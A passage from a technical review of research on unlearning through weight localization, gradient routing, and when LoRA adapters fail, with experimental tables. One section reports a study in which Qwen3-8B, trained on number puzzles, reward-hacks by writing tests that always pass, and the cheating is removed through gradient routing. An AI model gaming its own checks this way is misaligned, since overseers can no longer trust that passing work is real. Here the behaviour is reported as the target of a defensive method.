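| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Judging by the original prompt, training the weights chosen by attribution patching seemed to remove the knowledge completely, but the model still answered three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup MLPs worked far better. Training the whole model came fairly close to that result, so most of the gap between lookup and tracing comes from how badly the tracing methods did. Guessing among four sports would score 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model has partly learned to avoid the answer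 "basketball", which is different from not knowing who plays it.

The random set is not a useful control here because it hardly unlearned anything, even on the original prompt. This may be due to the learning rate. Guo and colleagues tuned the rate for the lookup MLPs, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for the random set. Xu and Zhang's experiments show that a random set can do very badly at the wrong rate.

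Lookup localization had its clearest advantage when Guo and colleagues trained the model to give a false sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes. After lookup edits, the model gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than after edits using any other localization. When they changed every player of one sport to golf, the methods performed about the same. Perhaps fine-tuning can make that change late in the network, by turning one sport into another, without altering what the model looks up about each player. On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions and, in most cases, to paraphrases, and they had slightly fewer side effects on neighbouring facts.

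Guo and colleagues also ran the split relearning test on the chosen athletes. Further training on half of the athletes brought back as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. However, they describe the whole-model, all-MLP and random baselines as "competitive" with lookup on this test in their appendix. On CounterFact, no more than 7% came back after any method, so the test couldn't separate them. These results are good evidence that tracing picks a poor place for lasting removal, but weak evidence that the lookup MLPs are better than a random choice.

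Probing the edited models gave similar results. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still recover almost every athlete's true sport from the early layers. They recovered it least often after lookup edits, although in Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or random MLPs lowered their accuracy about as much.

### Unlearning in the weights that learned

The idea that the model stores a fact in the lookup MLPs is still an inference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty with an oracle experiment. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors.

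1. They fine-tuned the whole model on 90% of the questions. The result has never seen the other 10%, so it is exactly what perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They picked 10% of the model's value vectors (columns of W_down) at random and trained only those on the remaining questions.
3. They unlearned these questions by training either the same value vectors or an equally large random set of other ones.

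Forgetting usually reduces retention somewhat, and methods that stop at different points are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues therefore measured both forgetting and retention throughout training and calculated the area under the curve that relates them, where a higher score means a better balance. They tried four unlearning methods. WGA directly lowers the probability of the old answers, NPO and DPO treat them as rejected answers, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the material.

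| Method | Llama, random | Llama, true location | OLMo, random | OLMo, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Over five seeds, no difference was significant on this measure or on a second one that compares forgetting at a fixed level of retention (all p-values were above 0.3). Five seeds could miss a small effect, but the differences are tiny and go in both directions.

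Lee and colleagues then wondered whether the unlearning methods were too indirect to benefit from the right location, since none of them specifies what the value vectors should become. They replaced the usual objectives with one that trains each MLP's output to match its output in the model from step 1. Training the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as training the vectors that had learned the material.

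This strongly supports the view that many sets of weights can produce the same change. The design may also explain why training the true location did not protect against side effects. Step 1 trained every weight on the retained questions, so the vectors chosen in step 2 already held some retained knowledge. Training them again puts that knowledge at risk, just as training other vectors does.

### Planting personal data

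Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, ran a similar experiment but also tested whether the knowledge came back. They planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups and assigned each its own random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually from across the network. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. The models couldn't memorize the details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, so a random set of weights must reach some minimum size to be sufficient here.

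They then used several methods to make the models forget three of the groups and keep the other three. Because they knew which weights stored each group's details, they could measure localization precision, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forgotten groups' set shows more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight outside it. This would be 0.5 by chance. The table below gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. Its middle columns show the percentage of tokens in the right answer that the model still predicted.

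| Method | Forgotten people | Retained people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train, and SimNPO trains the model against its old answers without choosing a location. Both methods suppressed many of the answers, but their changes fell on the right weights about as often as random changes would. OracleGrad, Boglioni and colleagues' own method, trains only the weights assigned to the forgotten groups, so its high precision is almost guaranteed and doesn't show whether precision is useful.

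Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on separate personal data and counted how many of the forgotten people's details resurfaced. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted resurfacing as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision on those fields was only 0.512 to 0.516, compared with 0.910 to 0.914 for OracleGrad. A method can therefore miss the storage weights almost entirely and still match OracleGrad on this test. After unlearning with MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, but Boglioni and colleagues treat this as an isolated exception.

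OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective as well as in which weights it trains. Its objective, gradient difference, raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. OracleGrad also trains only 15% of the eligible weights, while SimNPO can change them all. The paper doesn't test gradient difference on a random 15% of the weights or on the whole model, so OracleGrad's advantage on email addresses could come from the choice of weights, the objective or the restriction to fewer weights.

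Restricting training to some of the weights may matter a good deal by itself. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. Freezing any 85% of the weights might have prevented much of that damage. Freezing most of the model had that effect in Nur'aini and colleagues' experiments, whichever heads they trained.

### Cancelling knowledge and deleting it

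Even if OracleGrad's advantage comes from location, it is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention during unlearning, whereas Boglioni and colleagues measured how much of the removed knowledge returned after further training. Two models can have the same balance during unlearning and still differ in how much knowledge returns.

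An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, each with an activation m and a value vector v:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Suppose that learning a fact added (0, 2) to v₁, and that neurons 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1 on the question about it. Training at the true location can subtract (0, 2) from v₁. Training elsewhere can't change v₁, but it can subtract (0, 2) from v₂, which produces the same output on this question.

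In the second model, part of the fact returns if neuron 2 no longer fully cancels neuron 1. If a rephrased question gives neuron 1 an activation of 1 and neuron 2 an activation of 0.25, the first model still adds nothing, but the second adds (0, 2) − 0.25 × (0, 2) = (0, 1.5), which is three-quarters of the fact. On the original question, half of the fact would return if further training happened to undo half of the change to v₂.

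Something like this must have happened in Lee and colleagues' random condition, because the vectors that learned the material were frozen throughout and the other vectors could only compensate for them. Nobody measured how fragile the compensation was, and with thousands of neurons it might hold up well over many wordings. Training at the true location doesn't guarantee deletion either, because the trained vectors can also learn to cancel one another on the forget set. The example explains how location could affect durability, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

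### Weights that later training leaves alone

Training certain weights could also make removal last for a reason unrelated to where the model stored the knowledge. A weight gets no gradient when its input is zero, so if its input stays at zero throughout a later training run, any earlier change to that weight survives.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, turned this into a prediction. For each weight w, they compared the typical size of its input on the two sets of data:

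forget importance = |w| × (input on forget set / input on retain set)

retain importance = |w| × (input on retain set / input on forget set)

Their score measures whether unlearning changed the first kind of weight more than the second:

score = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers have the same pattern of large and small entries. Computing the score takes only the two versions of the model and some examples, with no further training.

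Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that later returned. The total distance the weights had moved, which earlier work proposed as a predictor, had a correlation of only −0.36. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues left out models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for the distance. The score's correlation held even though the later training included forgotten material, which activates the relevant inputs again and should weaken the argument.

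Of these results, this one comes closest to predicting durability from the choice of weights. But the score distinguishes pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, from ordinary training methods much better than it ranks the ordinary methods. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect other differences between pruning and training.

The more lasting removal also did more damage to the model's general knowledge. On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, their pruning method lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and it stayed at 41.7% after further training. RMU lowered accuracy to 47.9%, but further training raised it to 55.2%. Pruning cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%.

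### A matched control, in image classifiers

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control that LACUNA lacks, though on small image classifiers. They made a network forget one class of image, using the same objective, learning rate and number of steps each time. Training could change the weights with the largest gradients on the forgotten class, a random set of the same size, or every weight.

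The forgotten class could be recovered equally well from the network's internal representations in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a simple recovery test scored about 52 points higher on these networks than on one trained without the class. Choosing weights by their gradients therefore did not make the removal more thorough.

Habbati and colleagues explain this by the concentration of gradients in the last layers, which held about 92% of the squared gradient before any mask was applied. All three versions therefore made most of their changes there. The gradient-based masks also overlapped heavily between classes, so they were hardly specific to the forgotten class. When the researchers froze the last layers and trained only the earlier ones, the network could stop naming the class, but a linear probe could still identify it.

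The experiment shows that choosing weights with a gradient mask doesn't help. It doesn't rule out a benefit from training the weights that actually hold the knowledge, because the mask may not find them. It also tested whether a class could be read from the network's representations, which is a different test from retraining the network. The experiment does show that a method can look well targeted even when the targeting contributes nothing to its results.

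### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

Developers could avoid the search by controlling where a model learns something. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this, and LACUNA uses a version of it to plant its data. During training, a mask determines which weights each piece of text may update. The developer directs the updates from unwanted text to a reserved part of the network and deletes that part afterwards.

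The labels don't have to mark all the related text. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they hadn't routed those words there. They call this absorption. Once a region has begun to specialize, related text tends to update it even without a label.

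Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied an improved version to a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Biology articles could update only those weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

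They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| How the model lost biology | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 |
| Never saw biology articles | 325 |
| Never saw biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
| Gradient routing and deletion | 350 |

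By this measure, deletion after routing was about as lasting as never teaching the subject. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues caution that the models are small and that they measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they can do anything dangerous. The comparison with RMU also changes the whole training procedure, so it can't isolate the effect of location.

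A control in more recent work comes closer to doing so. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles. The model also writes the test that checks its answer, so it can cheat by writing a test that always passes. They added two sets of new neurons to the model. When a monitor caught the model cheating, training on that attempt updated only one of the sets. After training, they deleted this set.

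Before the deletion, the model cheated in this way on up to 38% of its attempts, and afterwards it hardly cheated. In the control, where both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, deleting the same set left a model that still cheated about 22% of the time. So deleting the set removed the behaviour only if training had confined the behaviour there. Cheating was measured just after deletion, so the result doesn't show whether it would return with more training.

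With gradient routing, the developer doesn't have to predict which weights will hold the knowledge, because the training procedure determines this. The method doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, and the developer has to decide early on what might need removing.

### Knowledge that shares its structure

Researchers can also use gradient routing to test an idea behind much of this work, that knowledge is harder to remove when it shares structure with knowledge the model should keep. They call this sharing entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six Wikipedia models of the same kind, each with routing for a different share of the training steps: the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. More routing made a model's representations of biology more distinct from those of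 other subjects.

They ran three ordinary unlearning methods on every model, without deleting the reserved weights or giving the methods any information about routing. With WGA and RMU, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most entangled model did, for the same amount of forgetting. With the third method, which pushes the weights far from their starting point, the loss was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped.

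This suggests that the model's internal layout affects how much damage unlearning does, even when the unlearning method doesn't use that layout. It also fits Lee and colleagues' result, in which the location of the planted knowledge was known, but the value vectors there were also used for the retained material. Knowing the location therefore gave no way to protect that material.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that routing may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, since routing also gathers knowledge of biology into a few weights. Separating the effects of location and entanglement would require models in which the knowledge sits in a small set of weights but still shares its representations with other subjects. The experiment measured side effects, so it doesn't show whether disentangled knowledge stays removed longer.

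### The missing control

The missing control is a run in LACUNA that trains a random set of weights and otherwise matches OracleGrad. It could use Boglioni and colleagues' existing models, in which the six groups use 30% of the eligible weights and the other 70% belong to no group. One could draw several random sets from that 70%, each the same size as the set for the forgotten groups, and train them with gradient difference. A third kind of run would train all the weights with the same objective.

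Each kind of run would need its own learning rate, and the comparison should use models that have forgotten the same amount and kept the same general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares saved versions of its models with almost identical levels of forgetting, because the change in a model's score after relearning is hard to interpret when the models start from different scores.

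All the models would then get the same further training. If the models trained on random sets of weights leaked more than the one trained at the true location, the planted weights would matter for lasting removal even though they don't matter for the answers. If they leaked equally little, OracleGrad's advantage would come from its objective or from training fewer weights, and the view that many different sets of weights can work would also hold for removal. The test should include email addresses, phone numbers and licence numbers, because a location effect that appears for only one kind of data would need a different explanation.

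## When low-rank adapters fail, and whether the mechanism could have warned of it

Most people who restrict fine-tuning do so because full fine-tuning needs too much memory, not because they want to remove anything. They use LoRA, and they want to know in advance whether an adapter will do as well as full fine-tuning.

An adapter can fail in three ways. Its rank may be too low to represent the weight change the task needs. It may have too few trainable parameters to hold the information in the data. Or it may be applied to the wrong matrices, as when an adapter on w3 in the three-weight network is meant to change y.

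The causes of a low-rank adapter's failure are easy to confuse. Raising the rank of an ordinary adapter also adds parameters, so an improvement doesn't show whether the adapter lacked rank or parameters. If raising the rank doesn't help at all, the adapter may be on the wrong matrices, or the learning rate may be wrong. Knowledge of the mechanism should be most useful for choosing which matrices to adapt.

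### What a low rank leaves out

Let D be the change that full fine-tuning would make to a matrix, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the strengths of the pieces in its singular value decomposition, from strongest to weakest. The best approximation of rank r keeps the r strongest pieces and drops the rest. The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared strengths, so

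share kept = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the strengths are 10, 5, 1 and 1, a rank-2 matrix can keep at most 125/127, or 98.4%, of the total squared strength. If all four strengths are equal, it can keep at most 50%.

A real adapter has help from adapters in other layers. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how much. In their simplest case, the frozen network just multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and the target is a single matrix. Let E be the difference between the target and the product of the frozen matrices. If every layer gets an adapter of rank R, then under mild conditions the smallest possible error is

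error = σ_(RL+1) of E

Here the error is the strength of the strongest missing piece. Ranks add up across layers, so with strengths 10, 5, 1 and 1, a rank-1 adapter on one layer leaves an error of 5, rank-1 adapters on two layers leave an error of 1, and rank-1 adapters on four layers leave no error.

For networks with a simple nonlinear function between layers, they proved that adapters can match a smaller target exactly if

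rank ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of frozen network)

A four-layer network of width 16 therefore needs rank 8 to match any two-layer target of the same width. In experiments on networks of this size, trained adapters had close to zero error from rank 8 upwards. For transformers, the sufficient rank is half the width of the residual stream, or 2,048 in a model with a width of 4,096. Most people use ranks between 8 and 64.

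That gap is less alarming than it looks, because the theorem covers the worst case, in which the adapters must turn one model into any other of the same size, even if the first has random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that is already close to the target, and Zeng and Lee show that a smaller difference needs a lower rank. They also left out the skip connections around each block to make the proof tractable. They prove only that suitable adapters exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

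They also prove that if a network has random weights and its first layer stays frozen, training the later layers cannot make it match even a one-layer target exactly. The first layer is therefore a necessary set in the strict sense. But the proof assumes random weights and an exact match, and neither condition holds when developers fine-tune models.

A poor match in weights can also be a good match in behaviour. On an input x, the change in a matrix's output is Dx. Suppose D has four equally strong pieces, but the task's inputs lie along only two of D's four input directions. A rank-2 adapter made of the two corresponding pieces reproduces every output exactly, with half of D's squared size. A good match in weights can likewise be a poor match in behaviour. Suppose the strengths are 10, 5, 1 and 1, and an input has length 1 along the first direction and 20 along the third. The first piece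 contributes 10 to the output and the third contributes 20, but the best rank-2 approximation to D drops the third.

Someone who knew which directions the task uses could therefore choose a better adapter than someone who knew only the strengths. Mechanistic knowledge could help here much as it did in Goodfire's experiment, where the useful knowledge was a pair of directions within one matrix.

### Learning less and forgetting less

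Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that first made many people doubt LoRA, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of domain text. They also tried instruction tuning on question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics, and up to 16 passes through the data. They tested LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256 on every type of matrix and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table shows the best scores, in per cent, on short Python problems for code and on GSM8K for mathematics.

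| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 |

Low-rank adapters did clearly worse than full fine-tuning when trained on billions of tokens, and the gap widened with more data. On the smaller instruction sets, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Lower ranks still fell short on code, where rank 16 scored 35.8% after four passes and rank 64 scored 41.7%. On mathematics, rank 64 reached 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English word problems are closer to the model's pretraining text than code is, so fine-tuning has less to change.

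However, adapters did less damage to the model's existing abilities. After continued pretraining on code, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 61.7% with a rank-256 adapter and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After instruction tuning on mathematics, the two averages were almost the same (56.7% and 55.9%).

They then looked at the changes that full fine-tuning had made during continued pretraining on code. Even at the earliest checkpoint, capturing 90% of a change took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people normally give an adapter. But they also found that adding a little random noise to a matrix gives a similar spread of singular values, which is Altaf's objection to measuring the rank of updates. They concede that full fine-tuning may find a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists, and that rebuilding the matrix may take a higher rank than the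 task does. So the rank of a full update is a poor guide to the rank an adapter needs, and it doesn't show that the adapters failed because their rank was too low. It is also known only after the training that the adapter was supposed to replace.

### New directions that full fine-tuning doesn't create

Two models with the same score can still differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed each weight matrix before and after training and compared the strongest directions. They studied RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and several Llama models, including the code and mathematics models from Biderman and colleagues' study.

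Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the original directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions. A direction in the tuned matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Such a direction can exist even though the original directions span the whole space. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all of the original directions has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each.

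In LLaMA2-7B, adapters produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the model trained on mathematics had none among its strongest directions, and fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. A low-rank adapter must put its whole change into a few directions, so those directions become strong.

Intruders also affect the model's behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down after training, the model became much better again at predicting its pretraining text and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Scaling down other directions didn't have this effect. They also found that different learning rates and adapter scales could give nearly the same task accuracy but very different amounts of forgetting, in some cases more than full fine-tuning caused. LoRA therefore tends to forget less, but this depends on the settings. When they trained models on several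 tasks in a row, intruders accumulated and the adapted models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

An adapter can perform well enough on the task and still be a poor choice because of its side effects. A map of the task's circuit wouldn't have predicted this, because the intruder dimensions come from the form of the update. Reducing the damage doesn't seem to require knowing the circuit either. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalizes changes that strongly affect the loss on a sample of general data. This preserved about 4 percentage points more of the model's earlier performance than plain LoRA did, and using a broader sample preserved more.

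### Counting the information in the data

In September 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, offered a simpler account of when adapters fail. The company trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate for each rank. It mostly measured loss instead of test scores because loss gives smoother comparisons.

High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. They kept improving after that, but more slowly. They seem to have run out of capacity, since adapters that lacked the directions needed for the task would probably have lagged from the start. The two explanations overlap, though, because Biderman and colleagues found that the rank of the full fine-tuning update also grows with more data.

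Under the capacity account, one can estimate before training roughly how much text an adapter can store. Earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Text usually carries around 1 bit per token for a language model, and this is an upper bound on what there is to memorize. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could store the information in roughly 6 million tokens.

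The forecast is right for continued pretraining. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and, at 2 bits each, could store some 1.3 billion bits, far fewer than 20 billion tokens may contain. The forecast does badly on code instruction tuning, where the data holds at most about 73 million bits and a rank-64 adapter, with about 160 million parameters, could store 320 million. Yet rank 64 scored 8 points below rank 256 after the same four passes through the data, so storage space can't be the whole explanation. The 2-bit figure describes what a network can hold after very long training, and doesn't guarantee that a nearly full network learns efficiently. A small difference in loss may also lead to a larger difference in how many generated programs work.

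Some adapters fail for reasons unrelated to their size. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit across 14 models), so an adapter trained at the full fine-tuning rate can fail simply because the rate is too low. Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't fix this. The company attributes this to training the product of B and A, which behaves differently from training W directly.

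### Reinforcement learning with almost no parameters

The most successful prediction from counting information is about RL. In the usual RL methods, even a long answer gets only one score, which provides about 1 bit if it just marks the answer right or wrong. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has almost ten times that many parameters. As expected, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on this task and on GSM8K. On a larger and harder set of problems, adapters of different ranks again learned in almost the same way as full fine-tuning, and models trained by either method began to check their work and backtrack.

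In February 2026, Morris and colleagues showed how loose this upper bound is. The adapter in their best-known run on GSM8K has 13 numbers, which take up only 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes, so the scores could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The information count correctly predicts that a small adapter is enough, but here it overestimates the size needed by a factor of more than 400.

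The adapter, called TinyLoRA, keeps rank and number of parameters apart, which ordinary LoRA can't do:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the two largest singular values of W and their singular vectors, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many matrices can share. Every adapted matrix can change, but matrices that share v can't change independently.

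TinyLoRA works well even though it can only recombine a matrix's two strongest directions, and including more than two made results worse. RL may usually avoid the strongest directions, as Zhu and colleagues argue on geometric grounds, but it evidently doesn't have to.

When matrices had to share parameters, grouping those of the same type, such as query matrices, brought no benefit, but grouping those at a similar depth, whatever their type, worked better. One would expect the opposite if a matrix's type were a good guide to its role in the task.

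Harder tasks require training more parameters. On six mathematical benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model about two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training 16 parameters gave less than a third of that gain, and training 252 gave about four-fifths. Morris and colleagues expect that very large models will need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, though they tested only mathematics.

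### What separated success from failure

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than RL when both trained the same small number of parameters on the same problems. The type of training signal can explain this gap, but knowledge of the original model's mechanisms can't, because both methods started from the same model.

The number of parameters that must be trained depends on the model as well as the training signal. With the same data and the same kind of reward, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Training fewer than five parameters barely helped Llama, while training just one raised a Qwen model's accuracy by about 5 points. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge for these problems and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Qwen may also have seen similar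 problems in pretraining.

That explanation is about what a model can already do, and it can be partly tested without examining the model's internals. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* used a similar idea to build a training method without RL. The method uses the model's own answers and trains it only at the tokens where it is uncertain. It matched or beat RL-trained models on mathematics with far less computation. A circuit might eventually explain why training changes Qwen more easily than Llama, but in these experiments the useful predictions came from the data, the reward and the model's behaviour.

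### Attention or MLP matrices

Mechanistic knowledge ought to help decide where to place adapters, but the clearest finding about placement is crude. In Biderman and colleagues' tests on code, adapting only the attention matrices worked less well than adapting only the MLPs, and most of the benefit of adapting everything came from the MLPs.

*LoRA Without Regret* compares attention and MLP adapters with similar parameter counts. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on attention have 250 million parameters and rank-128 adapters on the MLPs have 240 million, and the MLP adapters did clearly better. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters brought no further gain. The MLP adapters also did better than the attention adapters on a small set of reasoning examples and in RL on mathematics.

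Zeng and Lee proved that, within a simplified class of transformers, adapters placed almost entirely on attention can turn any model into any other. So attention adapters can be sufficient in theory and still underperform in practice, given the ranks people use and the solutions that training reaches.

The mechanistic explanation for the MLPs' advantage is that they store knowledge, so new knowledge should go there. Thinking Machines prefers an explanation based on the number of weights. Early in training, an adapted model learns like a fully fine-tuned one only if the adapters cover the layers that contribute most to the gradient, which are usually the layers with the most weights. Both explanations predict the results so far. A task that relies mostly on attention, such as continuing a repeated pattern, could distinguish them. If MLP adapters also did better on that task, the number of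 weights would be the better guide to where adapters should go.

### A trace that shows where not to train

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, used causal tracing to choose between layers. They adapted the method to long answers by summing the effects over every token of the solution. In Llama2-7B, the lower layers had the largest effects for common sense, mathematics and code. In versions fine-tuned on these subjects, the largest effects were in higher layers.

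They then trained an adapter on one layer at a time, using math problems. Adapters on lower layers brought little improvement and did the most damage to general knowledge, while those on higher layers brought more improvement and did less damage.

This is a bad result for locate-then-tune, because the trace for mathematics in the original model pointed to the lower layers, and those were the worst ones to train. The result better fits the view that mechanisms move, since the layers that trained well were the ones where the trace ended up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trace of general knowledge should instead be used to decide what to protect, and their method penalizes changes to an adapter more heavily in lower layers.

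However, the version they recommend skips the tracing to save time. It uses a fixed schedule inspired by tracing, with a full penalty in the first third of the layers, a decreasing one in the middle third and a small one in the last. The evidence that it protects knowledge is also weak. After training on common-sense questions, Llama-7B scored 28.3% on MMLU with the penalty and 23.1% with plain LoRA, but the original model scored only 29.8%, and guessing gives 25%.

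In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) studied a task in which a model must decide which sense of a word a sentence uses. Using causal tests, they found that LoRA creates new directions for telling the senses apart, mainly in the middle layers and at the tokens that matter for the decision. They then designed an adapter with more of its capacity in those layers. It did better on both the kind of text it was trained on and other kinds, without a larger training budget.

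This is encouraging, especially the improvement on other kinds of text, where ordinary adapters often do badly. But the choice of layers came from studying what LoRA had learned, so the causal map contains information from an earlier training run. The new design also promotes more varied ranks and slightly adjusts the answer tokens. To attribute the advantage to the causal map, one would have to keep these two changes, concentrate the same capacity in other layers, and see the advantage disappear.

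### Allocating rank before training

A cheap alternative is to put more rank where the gradient is large. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) derives the basis for such rules. At the start, B is zero and A is fixed for the first step, so a step with learning rate η lowers the loss by approximately

η × (squared size of the gradient with respect to B)

The gradient with respect to B contains only the part of the full gradient that lies in the directions spanned by the rows of A. If A spans 8 random directions out of 4,096, that part has on average 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of the full gradient's squared norm. Choosing better directions can therefore make the first step much more effective. The formula doesn't cover later steps, when A changes too.

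*IFCLoRA*, from July 2026, tests whether a map of the model's internal connections does better than such a rule. Its method chooses all the ranks in advance, in four steps:

1. Run the original model on 128 examples of the task. For each attention matrix in turn, set its output to zero and measure how much the outputs of the next 15 matrices change.
2. Treat these effects as the links of a network, and score each matrix by how much influence can flow through it from the input side to the output side.
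3. Combine this score with a measure of the gradient at each matrix, with most of the weight on the first.
4. Give each matrix a rank between 2 and 32 according to its score, with an average of 8.

The method also uses the measured effects to choose each adapter's starting directions. The whole preparation took 34 minutes, compared with about three and a half hours of training. The GSM8K accuracies below are percentages averaged over three runs.

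| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, equal ranks | 67.8 | 42.1 |
| Mapped ranks, shuffled between matrices | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| Mapped ranks | 71.1 | 51.7 |
| LoRA+, equal ranks | 71.3 | 52.0 |
| GoRA, gradient-based | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Mapped ranks and starting directions | 72.5 | 55.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.7 | 59.2 |

The shuffled run is the right kind of control because it uses the same ranks but assigns them to the wrong matrices. Accuracy drops by 2.3 and 5.3 points, so it matters which matrices get the capacity. A procedure that used only the original model and some task examples found a good assignment.

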